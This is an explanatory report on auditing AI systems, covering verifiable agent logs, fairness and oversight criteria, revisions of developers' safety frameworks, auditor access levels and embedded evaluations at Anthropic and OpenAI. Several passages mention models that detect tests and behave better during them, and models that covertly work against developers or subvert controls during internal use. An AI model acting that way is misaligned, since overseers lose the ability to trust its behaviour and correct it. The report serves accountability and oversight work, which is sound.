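A hash chain protects whatever the company puts into the log, including false entries. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on an AI coding agent. The software that runs the agent also writes its log, and they made it omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

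Omissions also happen without any intent to deceive. In the same research, a widely used program called SWE-agent saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs. It refused some of the model's requests to use tools and recorded neither the request nor the refusal. Some designers of secure logs say they do not address this problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, lists completeness as a non-goal.

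Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place, then asked AI models and people to identify the altered ones. The model that best distinguished the two sets flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. A majority vote of three human readers flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

A second log, written by a separate program, worked much better. The researchers placed this program between the agent and the outside world, where it recorded every message to and from the model and every process the agent started. They then compared the two logs mechanically, using rules fixed in advance. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the detection rate could be lower in a large company's systems. Financial auditors have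 long used the same principle to test whether a client's books are complete, comparing them with confirmations from third parties.

Zhao uses the same method in the email example. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. The auditor can tell that one email is unaccounted for, but not whether the agent or a person using the same account sent it.

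Human decisions are harder to check in this way. If a director writes "I considered all the objections", no gateway can confirm it, but an auditor can compare the entry with the objectors' emails or with an outside tester's copy of the results. A company that wants auditors to believe its records should therefore have people outside the product team hold some of them.

### Personal data and sheer volume

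A log of hiring decisions contains applicants' names, work histories and scores, which the company may have to delete. Deleting an entry would break the chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* avoids this by storing the personal details separately in encrypted form and chaining only their fingerprints. After it erases the details, an auditor can still verify the chain and confirm that a decision took place, but can no longer see what the decision was about. In a sample audit finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company deleted conversations under its normal retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident. A company can reduce this risk by keeping records connected with a complaint longer than the rest, whatever minimum period the law sets.

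Logs can also harm the staff they describe. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to monitor workers, and propose recording who views the logs.

Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy system to generate millions of records. A company could log everything faithfully and still leave its one important waiver where no auditor would find it. They would label every entry with its type and the version it concerns, so that an auditor can find all the waivers that apply to version 3. Software can then check simple rules across the whole log, for instance that an approval precedes every release.

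### Can AI systems be audited at all?

Much of the difficulty in auditing AI comes from poor record-keeping, which companies could improve. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry, especially when working on several projects at once. They also cite interviews with 35 auditors, which found that many auditing tools exist but do not adequately support accountability. Systems that keep learning from their users pose a more fundamental problem, because they have no fixed dataset for an auditor to inspect and can change quickly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, began posting racist messages within 24 hours of its release in 2016.

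Dai and colleagues examined 16 software frameworks that developers use to run AI agents, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. In their own test, checking each action in advance and recording it securely added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so computing time does not seem to be the obstacle.

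Avin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no logging standards yet covered the range of AI applications. By September 2026, according to Zhao, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. Draft guidance from NIST on documenting AI covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no set place to record how a company's approval step works. Zhao also finds that the available drafts specify what to log but not which records would settle a particular claim. A company that says a person approves every release still has to decide for itself, before the first release, which record will prove it and who will keep the second copy.

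## How are broad AI principles turned into something an auditor can check?

A principle such as "our software treats applicants fairly" is too broad for an auditor to know which records to request. Someone must first narrow it to a claim about a particular system, then choose a criterion for judging that claim and a test based on the criterion. The auditor compares the evidence from the test with the criterion to reach a finding. Each step involves a choice that could change the finding, so readers need to know the choices as well as the result.

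*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) uses the term "proof propositions" for what an audit sets out to establish, and takes them partly from published AI principles. The paper cites a Japanese government report that identified 22 values in various countries' principles and guidelines, and says existing criteria probably cannot cover every proposition in an AI audit.

### Fairness in hiring

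The table follows the chain for the company whose hiring software favours men.

| Step | The hiring company's version |
|---|---|
| Principle | AI should treat people fairly. |
| Claim | Version 3 recommends women and men at similar rates. |
| Criterion | Among people who applied from January to June, the lower recommendation rate is at least 0.80 of the higher one. |
| Test | The auditor counts applicants and recommendations in the company's log and divides one rate by the other. |
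| Evidence | Version 3 recommended 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 210 of 1,000 women (21%), and 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. |
| Finding | Version 3 does not meet the criterion. |

The company could have reached a different result by defining success as an interview rather than a recommendation. If recruiters went on to interview 150 of the men and 126 of the women, the interview rates would be 15% and 12.6%, and the ratio would be 0.84, which passes. Recruiters would have partly corrected for the software by interviewing a larger share of the women it recommended than of the men. The company's claim is about the software, so the auditor should use the recommendation rate.

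*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* turns New York City's law on hiring software into 14 criteria. Eight cover the statistics and require the company to define the tool, the dataset, the demographic groups and the outcome that counts as success. Three require the company to make someone accountable for bias, define that person's duties and show that the person carried them out. The last three require a risk assessment. The criterion on impact ratios, which compare outcomes between demographic groups, requires only disclosure, so a company with a ratio of 0.70 could meet it.

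The framework also has auditors check statistical significance, because small samples can mislead. If the software treated both sexes alike, a gap as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about four times in a million. With 100 men and 100 women, the same rates would give the same ratio of 0.70, and so the same result under a criterion that sets only a minimum ratio, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

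The New York law covers combinations of sex and race or ethnicity as well as each category separately. Suppose 500 people apply from each of four groups, and the software recommends 150 white men, 135 Black men, 135 white women and 105 Black women. The rate for women is 0.84 of the rate for men (240 ÷ 285), and the rate for Black applicants is the same fraction of the rate for white applicants. Both ratios pass, but the rate for Black women is only 0.70 of the rate for white men.

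A risk assessment can reveal problems that no ratio on the auditor's list would show. In one of the framework's examples, the software splits its list of candidates into pages, and recruiters mostly contact people on the first page. The software could recommend men and women equally often and still put most of the women on page two. Under the framework, an auditor who learns this tells the colleague checking the statistics, who can then ask whether the company measured the right outcome.

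### Human oversight

Many sets of principles also call for human oversight, which is harder to measure. Suppose the hiring company claims that a recruiter reviews every rejection before the software sends it. An auditor could adopt the criterion that the log must show a named recruiter's approval before each rejection was sent. But the company would meet that criterion even if one recruiter approved 400 rejections in an hour, or one every nine seconds, and it is doubtful that approvals made that quickly involve any oversight.

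Recruiters may rarely overrule the software because it is accurate or because they are not paying attention, so counting how often they do it does not show whether their oversight works. A better test would be for the auditor to add 50 applications that the software wrongly rejects and count how many the recruiters rescue. If they rescue 12, they catch 24% of the planted errors. Oversight has no widely used threshold comparable to the four-fifths rule, so the auditor and the company would have to agree on a pass mark before the test.

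Recruiters also need the power to act on what they notice. The New York criteria similarly require that the person accountable for bias have real influence over changes to the product. An auditor can check for such power using job descriptions, interviews and past cases in which someone tried to overrule the software.

An honest report on oversight would therefore state that recruiters approved every rejection, caught 24% of planted errors, and had authority to reverse a decision. Whether this amounts to "meaningful" oversight is a judgement, and the auditor should label it as one. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found limited work on evaluating accountability in AI systems. One proposal it describes is to check whether an assessor can identify each step of a decision and examine it separately. In this case,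 that would mean separating the software's recommendation from the recruiter's response.

A company can also state in advance what would prove its claim false. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI agents, lists its own claims and the conditions that would falsify the most vulnerable ones. The hiring company could commit to withdrawing its claim of human review if recruiters missed more than half of the planted errors.

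An audit can change the practices it measures. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". A company that knows its auditor counts approvals may redesign its oversight to produce approvals. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that when meeting a numerical limit costs money, companies tend to get as close to it as they can. The hiring company, for example, might stop adjusting its software once the ratio reached 0.81.

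### Which yardstick?

Companies and auditors usually base their criteria on a published document. The five in the table differ greatly in how much work they need before an auditor can check against them.

| Yardstick | Who wrote it | How specific it is | Can a company fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, updated 2024) | Governments, through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation | Broad values such as fairness, transparency and accountability | Not formally. There is no test or certificate. |
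| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | NIST | Lists of outcomes, such as evaluating bias and documenting the results, without thresholds | No. It is voluntary guidance, though a company can fall short of a criterion that someone derives from it. |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Experts working through two international standards bodies | Requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including policies, risk assessments and internal audits | Yes. A certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate. |
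| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Independent experts, in a process run by the European Commission | Detailed commitments on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security | Yes. The Commission can judge that a signatory has not kept to it. |
| Developers' safety frameworks (since 2023) | Each company, for itself | Varies from exact deadlines to statements of intent | Yes, where the wording is definite enough, but the company can rewrite it. |

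A company that says it "follows" the OECD principles or the NIST framework tells an auditor very little, because almost any serious effort would qualify. ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to fail, but it is a standard for management. The hiring company could therefore be certified even if its software had a ratio of 0.70, as long as it had assessed the risk and dealt with it as its own policies required.

The EU code and the safety frameworks come closest to addressing the dangers that frontier developers say they worry about, but both leave important thresholds to the developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm, including help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level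 can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This threshold was definite enough for OpenAI to conclude that Astra had crossed it, but auditors could still disagree about how many systems count as "many".

Companies increasingly have to meet several standards at once. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the EU code and Californian law. Such a document helps an auditor find the relevant practices, but the auditor still has to check whether the company follows them.

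### Keeping the rules and having good rules

Suppose the hiring company's own policy required a ratio of only 0.60. Its software, at 0.70, would pass an audit against that policy. A competitor that promised 0.95 and achieved 0.90 would fail, even though its software treated men and women more equally. A buyer who knew only which company had passed and which had failed could choose the less fair software.

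Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of review in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its safety framework, while an adequacy review examines whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to control the risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a review of its main procedural commitments, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check, for example, that the company published a report on its models' risks every three to six months and shared the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. Outside experts may also review the reasoning in a risk report and publish their disagreements.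 Anthropic guarantees this second kind of review in only two cases. One is when a report covers models capable of automating or dramatically accelerating AI research and also omits information that readers would need to assess the risk. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, requests a review. The Trust may ask for a private review instead of a public one.

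Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates how different the two tasks are. It presents part of its safety case as eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment (models behaving in ways their developers did not intend) is low. The numbering lets a critic reject one claim and explain why. But an auditor can't determine whether the expected harm is low by checking that the right executives approved the report.

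A clean compliance review is still useful, because there is little point in debating whether a company's written rules would be sufficient if the company does not follow them. But the public may mistake evidence of compliance for evidence of safety, especially when a company announces only that it "passed an independent review".

### How a compliance review would work

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess a framework. The least demanding is to grade each commitment as written, for instance as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Readers can easily match the grades to the framework, but vague commitments leave the grades open to interpretation.

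A more demanding method is to translate each commitment into controls, which are specific practices that a reviewer can look for. In one example, the objective is to keep a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after release. The controls might include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting about the safety case after each release. The reviewer would test a random sample of controls and report any failures. This makes missed work easier to spot, although a company could hold every meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case.

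The third method grades how well developed a process is. A company that has committed to forecasting when models will reach dangerous capabilities is at level 1 if it does little or no forecasting, level 3 if it forecasts consistently and uses the results in management decisions, and level 5 if its forecasts are as good as those of the best forecasters. Level 3 is often the target. The method suits complicated work that a yes-or-no control would oversimplify, but it takes a lot of work to set up and may reward tidy processes over urgent repairs.

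None of these methods can make a commitment checkable if it permits everything. Homewood and colleagues point to a line in Anthropic's 2025 policy that says the company "may" seek outside experts' views before making final decisions on its models. Anthropic could not break that commitment, so Homewood and colleagues recommend rewriting such clauses in "if-then" form to specify when the company must consult experts. When a commitment is too vague to assess, the reviewer can report that and ask for a clearer version.

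The proposed third-party compliance reviews range from "minimalist" to "comprehensive". In the minimalist version, an accounting firm grades the framework as written, using mainly high-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, on no fixed schedule. The company acknowledges the review publicly but does not have to delay anything because of it. The comprehensive version uses detailed controls and technical evidence, takes place every 12 months, and requires the company to delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. A company could truthfully call either one a third-party compliance review, so readers need to know which was done, because a review's depth limits how much assurance it can give.

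By May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning reviews of this kind, out of 12 companies with published frameworks.

A company must also be able to fail an audit. Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors should report a safety failure even if the company fixes it before release. If the hiring company retrained its software during the audit and raised the ratio from 0.70 to 0.82, the report should include both figures. Otherwise the company can use the audit as a round of testing, and the public never learns that it was ready to sell the earlier version. They also think auditors should worry when a company has no internal reports of safety failures, since a responsible company would have caught some itself.

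### When the rules change between audits

Suppose the hiring company's policy requires a ratio of at least 0.80 in January. The software's ratio falls to 0.70 in March, the company lowers its requirement to 0.65 in May, and the auditor arrives in December. The company would appear compliant all year if the auditor applied the December policy, even though it broke the policy then in force for two months. The auditor should use the version that applied at the time and report that the company loosened the rule after failing it.

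Frontier developers rewrite their frameworks often. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a reviewer covering a single year would have to work with all five. The July version, 3.4, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its list on 2 December.

Some revisions follow from missed commitments. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes includes an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, which reports that the company completed one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The change may well have been sensible, and outsiders know about the missed deadline because Anthropic disclosed it, but the same delay would comply with the new rule.

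Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it removed language implying that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic had also planned security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model, and the new version made this a recommendation for the whole industry instead. It also dropped a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, if a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

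Anthropic says that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It also says the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very costly safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and says that some of the old requirements were distorting safety work. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were negative at first but came to prefer an honest revision to a commitment the company would not have kept.

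Both sides have a point, and a compliance review would not settle the dispute. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the policy without telling readers that it had weakened a commitment. Under version 3.4, the board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text and a record of the differences by the day the new text takes effect. Outsiders can trace every change but are not guaranteed any warning, so a company with such a rule could drop a commitment on the day it was due.

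OpenAI has also revised its framework at consequential moments. In April 2025, it said that it might release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Its previous limit had been "medium" risk. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after Astra neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the model's abilities and the Hugging Face break-in as evidence of growing risk. New evidence of danger is a good reason to revise safety rules, and a revision may make them stricter. But a company also has the most to gain from loosening its rules at such times, so an auditor should compare the old and new texts clause by clause.

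### Who should write the standards?

Manheim and colleagues propose that an independent AI Audit Standards Board, rather than individual companies, set the standards for AI audits. They note that nobody would accept a business that set its own accounting standards. The board would be modeled on the bodies that oversee standards in accounting, aviation and nuclear power. Developers, auditors, governments and people whom AI systems might harm would all take part.

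They want a permanent board because they expect any fixed standard to become outdated quickly. A standard suited to ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would have been inadequate by the end of 2023, because by then the product had a new underlying model and could handle images. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began using language models to carry out multi-step plans, which no earlier internal audit had tested for. Published tests also lose value if their contents enter a model's training data, because the model can then score well through prior exposure to the test. A board could replace tests and retire old rules, whereas separate standards from many organisations tend to multiply and conflict.

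The main objection is that even a well-run board might settle on immature methods too soon. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's revisions partly because they do not expect current safety frameworks to remain adequate and think the industry should not commit to one approach prematurely. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. If a board had made the leading tests of 2023 compulsory, developers might have spent years passing them while more important dangers went unmeasured. Industry could also capture the board, a risk that *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* raises about standard-setting generally.

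Manheim and colleagues also oppose static standards, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. It depends largely on whether a board could revise its rules as fast as the technology changes while remaining independent of the companies that understand the technology best. Manheim and colleagues also distinguish between standards for AI systems and standards for audits, and a board could begin with standards for audits. Even before deciding how much risk is acceptable, it could require every auditor to state which version of a company's rules applied, which tests they ran and what failed before the company fixed it.

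## What must auditors be able to see, and who decides?

Once auditors have chosen a criterion, they need access to evidence to test it. A company that sells hiring software could let its auditor submit test CVs, inspect the model that scores them, or read the company's records and question its engineers. Each kind of access can expose errors that the others miss. In most AI audits so far, the audited company has decided which kinds to allow.

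### Three kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call these black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and observe the outputs, and has to guess which inputs to try. If the hiring model marks down any CV that mentions a particular women's college, an auditor could send thousands of CVs that don't mention the college and find nothing wrong.

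Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a chatbot misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who holds 1,000 test conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the public holds 10 million conversations a day with the same chatbot, the fault will occur about 1,000 times daily. More testing helps, but some models can detect a test and behave better during it, so even a million clean results may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in normal use.

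White-box access lets the auditor study the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it performs on a given input. The auditor can compute how a small change to the input would change the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause problems. With the hiring model, this search might lead the auditor to the name of the college. The auditor can also train the model a little further to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use. But researchers only partly understand how large models work, so an auditor may misread what they find. The auditor also can't tell from the weights whether managers knew about the college, or whether a recruiter checks the rejections.

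For that, the auditor needs outside-the-box access, which means access to the code, data, documents and internal test results, and to the people who produced them. The reliability of this evidence depends on the company's honesty and record-keeping. An auditor who relied on it alone might read that engineers had fixed the problem with the college, and not submit a CV to check.

Evaluators of frontier models have usually had more access than a customer but less than a researcher at the company. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let it use an API (an interface for using a model remotely) to query the final model and a "railfree" version that lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI also let METR read its answers to a questionnaire and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google,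 Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. Raw reasoning is valuable because a model may write there that it suspects a test. METR still had to rely on the companies' own descriptions for much of what surrounded the models.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose their level of access and their methods. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a model passed a thorough inspection or only answered some questions well.

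### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as a shorter way to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The levels rise as the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor works with | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited period with particular systems, and largely the information that the company supplies | There is probably no serious problem, if the company has been honest and complete |
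| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a wider look at how the organisation works | The same conclusion, with less dependence on the company's word |
| AAL-3 | Enough access and independent checking to look for deception | The company is unlikely to have hidden a serious problem |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can withstand deliberate deception | Even readers who deeply distrust the company can rely on the result |

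At AAL-1, the hiring company might hand its auditor a spreadsheet of selection rates. At AAL-2, the auditor might calculate the rates from the original logs and interview the people who tested the software. To approach AAL-3, the auditor could compare those logs with records held by the employers who received the recommendations, since the company could not easily have altered both. At AAL-4, the auditor would need to keep making these comparisons as the software changed.

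Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as roughly the best existing practice and AAL-2 as a realistic near-term goal for the leading developers. The higher levels still require technical and organisational advances. A company can therefore truthfully say it was independently audited even if the auditor could not have detected a lie. Publishing the assurance level would make this limitation clear.

### Working inside the company

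Embedded assessments are the main attempt to obtain evidence beyond what companies choose to share. Charnock and colleagues divide the evidence available to an embedded evaluator into three sources.

| Source | Examples | A question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Monitoring systems, training environments, internal models | Does the monitoring cover every AI agent that the company uses? |
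| Personnel | Interviews, demonstrations, meetings, messaging channels | Did anyone raise a concern that never reached a report? |
| Documentation | Test results, agents' logs, incident reports | What did the company do after the last serious alarm? |

Suppose a developer's policy requires staff to review every alarm about its AI agents within a day. An evaluator who read only the policy would be satisfied, but one who looks at the monitoring system finds 300 unopened alarms, which looks like negligence. An engineer then explains that the team ignores one type of alarm because it is nearly always false. The evaluator can now examine a sample of those alarms to check this. An evaluator working remotely from selected documents would probably not have known to ask about them.

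Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons for looking beyond a finished model. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out that a model can do serious harm inside a company long before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as how staff respond to suspicious behaviour. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the order of events supports its argument.

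The first two cases were small. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, and METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI that summer. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

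### The promises of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

"Employee-like" access is a poor audit criterion as it stands, because employees differ so much in what they can see. A recruiter at an AI company may know less about its models than an outside tester. Charnock and colleagues suggest a better benchmark, the access given to employees who do similar risk assessments or to senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models develop in training,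 follow the decisions about them and speak directly to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see.

Anthropic has carried out a good part of its promise with one organisation, METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). This access is close to the benchmark that Charnock and colleagues propose. Anthropic also named Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with several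 others, including Hugging Face.

The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had extensive access, but Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the public version. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain about it. Good access can let outsiders learn what a company knows, but on some questions the company doesn't know the answer either.

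OpenAI moved later and gave less. Ten days after Altman's promise, it set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It then announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Assessor | Scale | What it is to examine |
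|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Two assessments, one of them agreed only provisionally | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards), and the company's monitoring |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
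| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | A team of researchers working with Goodfire's own software | Problems that arise during training |

These are useful subjects, and the assessors are well qualified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of all four. But some of the projects can contribute more to accountability than others. Apollo's work comes closest to an audit because it is to test four stated claims, including that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the project looks much like contract work.

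Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's staff have much less access than an OpenAI employee. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They have to ask for anything more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It expects broader and deeper access in a follow-up in early 2027, but the two organizations have not settled the details.

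Access to staff is also narrow. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Employees may also hesitate to report a problem if the company will learn of the conversation first.

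OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. That access could still be narrower than an employee's, since an outsider may see one highly sensitive system and nothing of the organisation around it.

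Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's promise. According to Anthropic's summary of the accord, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI could meet that commitment by giving them much less than employee-like access, so an auditor checking whether OpenAI had kept its word would first have to decide which promise to check against.

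### Apollo's complaint

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed over the programme's scope. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of Apollo's whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions continued. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports both statements.

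The original announcement is consistent with both accounts. OpenAI had said that Apollo would assess its four claims in two stages and that the first would include "selected" models, stages of training and data. A narrow start would fit this description if OpenAI widened access later, and Chen's reference to "initial" access suggests that it might. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an assessment of models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment", though with scoped access. Six people who expected to work on all of that would have reason to object if they got access to only a small part of one training run.

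If Meinke's description is right, the restriction is serious, because Apollo can't tell from how OpenAI trained one model whether models tried to subvert controls during internal use. Nightingale judged the access insufficient to test the claims Apollo had agreed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

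The public knows about the disagreement because Apollo had secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator without that right might have had to either publish a weak report or withdraw without explanation. The dispute also shows why the parties should agree on the scope in detail before an assessment begins. Apollo's main leverage now is public criticism, which OpenAI has already said it resents.

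### Who can refuse?

Developers' published safety frameworks give them wide discretion over outside evaluation. Anthropic says that outside parties will conduct evaluations "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind uses the same phrase. OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Like the "may" clauses that Homewood and colleagues criticise, these commitments would be hard for a company to break.

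A company can also gain some control over an audit's result by choosing the examiner, even if it never interferes with the work. In September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit a model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The same month, it promised to let evaluators into its offices. Private evaluators may see more from inside the company than the institute would have seen from outside. But Anthropic did not select the institute and could not replace it, and because the institute's arrangement with developers was voluntary, it could not insist on testing the model.

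A developer that chooses its examiner may also control which individuals do the work and when. OpenAI reviews and approves the individual Transluce employees who will work on site, partly to screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. For timing, Charnock and colleagues list options ranging from assessments whenever the developer likes to unannounced ones at the evaluator's discretion. A company that knows the date can tidy up beforehand, as restaurants do before a scheduled hygiene inspection. In nuclear power, banking and meat production, inspectors already work on site without needing an invitation.

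Charnock and colleagues would reverse the usual presumption by giving evaluators whatever they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to disclose to them. They also recommend continuous assessments, because a review of last month's monitoring may not apply to this month's models. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI decides on each request, but Transluce can take a disagreement to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than having no appeal, but the committee is still part of OpenAI, even though it is outside management.

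### Secrets, security and the price of shallow access

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information from auditors. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and a detailed description of a company's monitoring would help people evade it. Training methods are valuable to competitors. Embedded evaluators are likely to come across such information even without looking for it, especially in a messaging system where staff discuss everything from safety tests to product plans. OpenAI's refusal to open Slack is therefore easier to defend than Von Arx's criticism suggests, although a company could open only the channels that concern safety.

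Charnock and colleagues propose that developers vet evaluators, supervise their work, keep them away from unrelated projects and limit what they take off site. Contracts can also require a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Working on site can improve security, because the evaluator uses the company's protected machines and the company doesn't have to send sensitive material elsewhere. This weakens the argument that deep access is too dangerous, since the company's own researchers already use the same systems under the same protections. The remaining danger is that each additional person with access could be targeted by spies or leak material.

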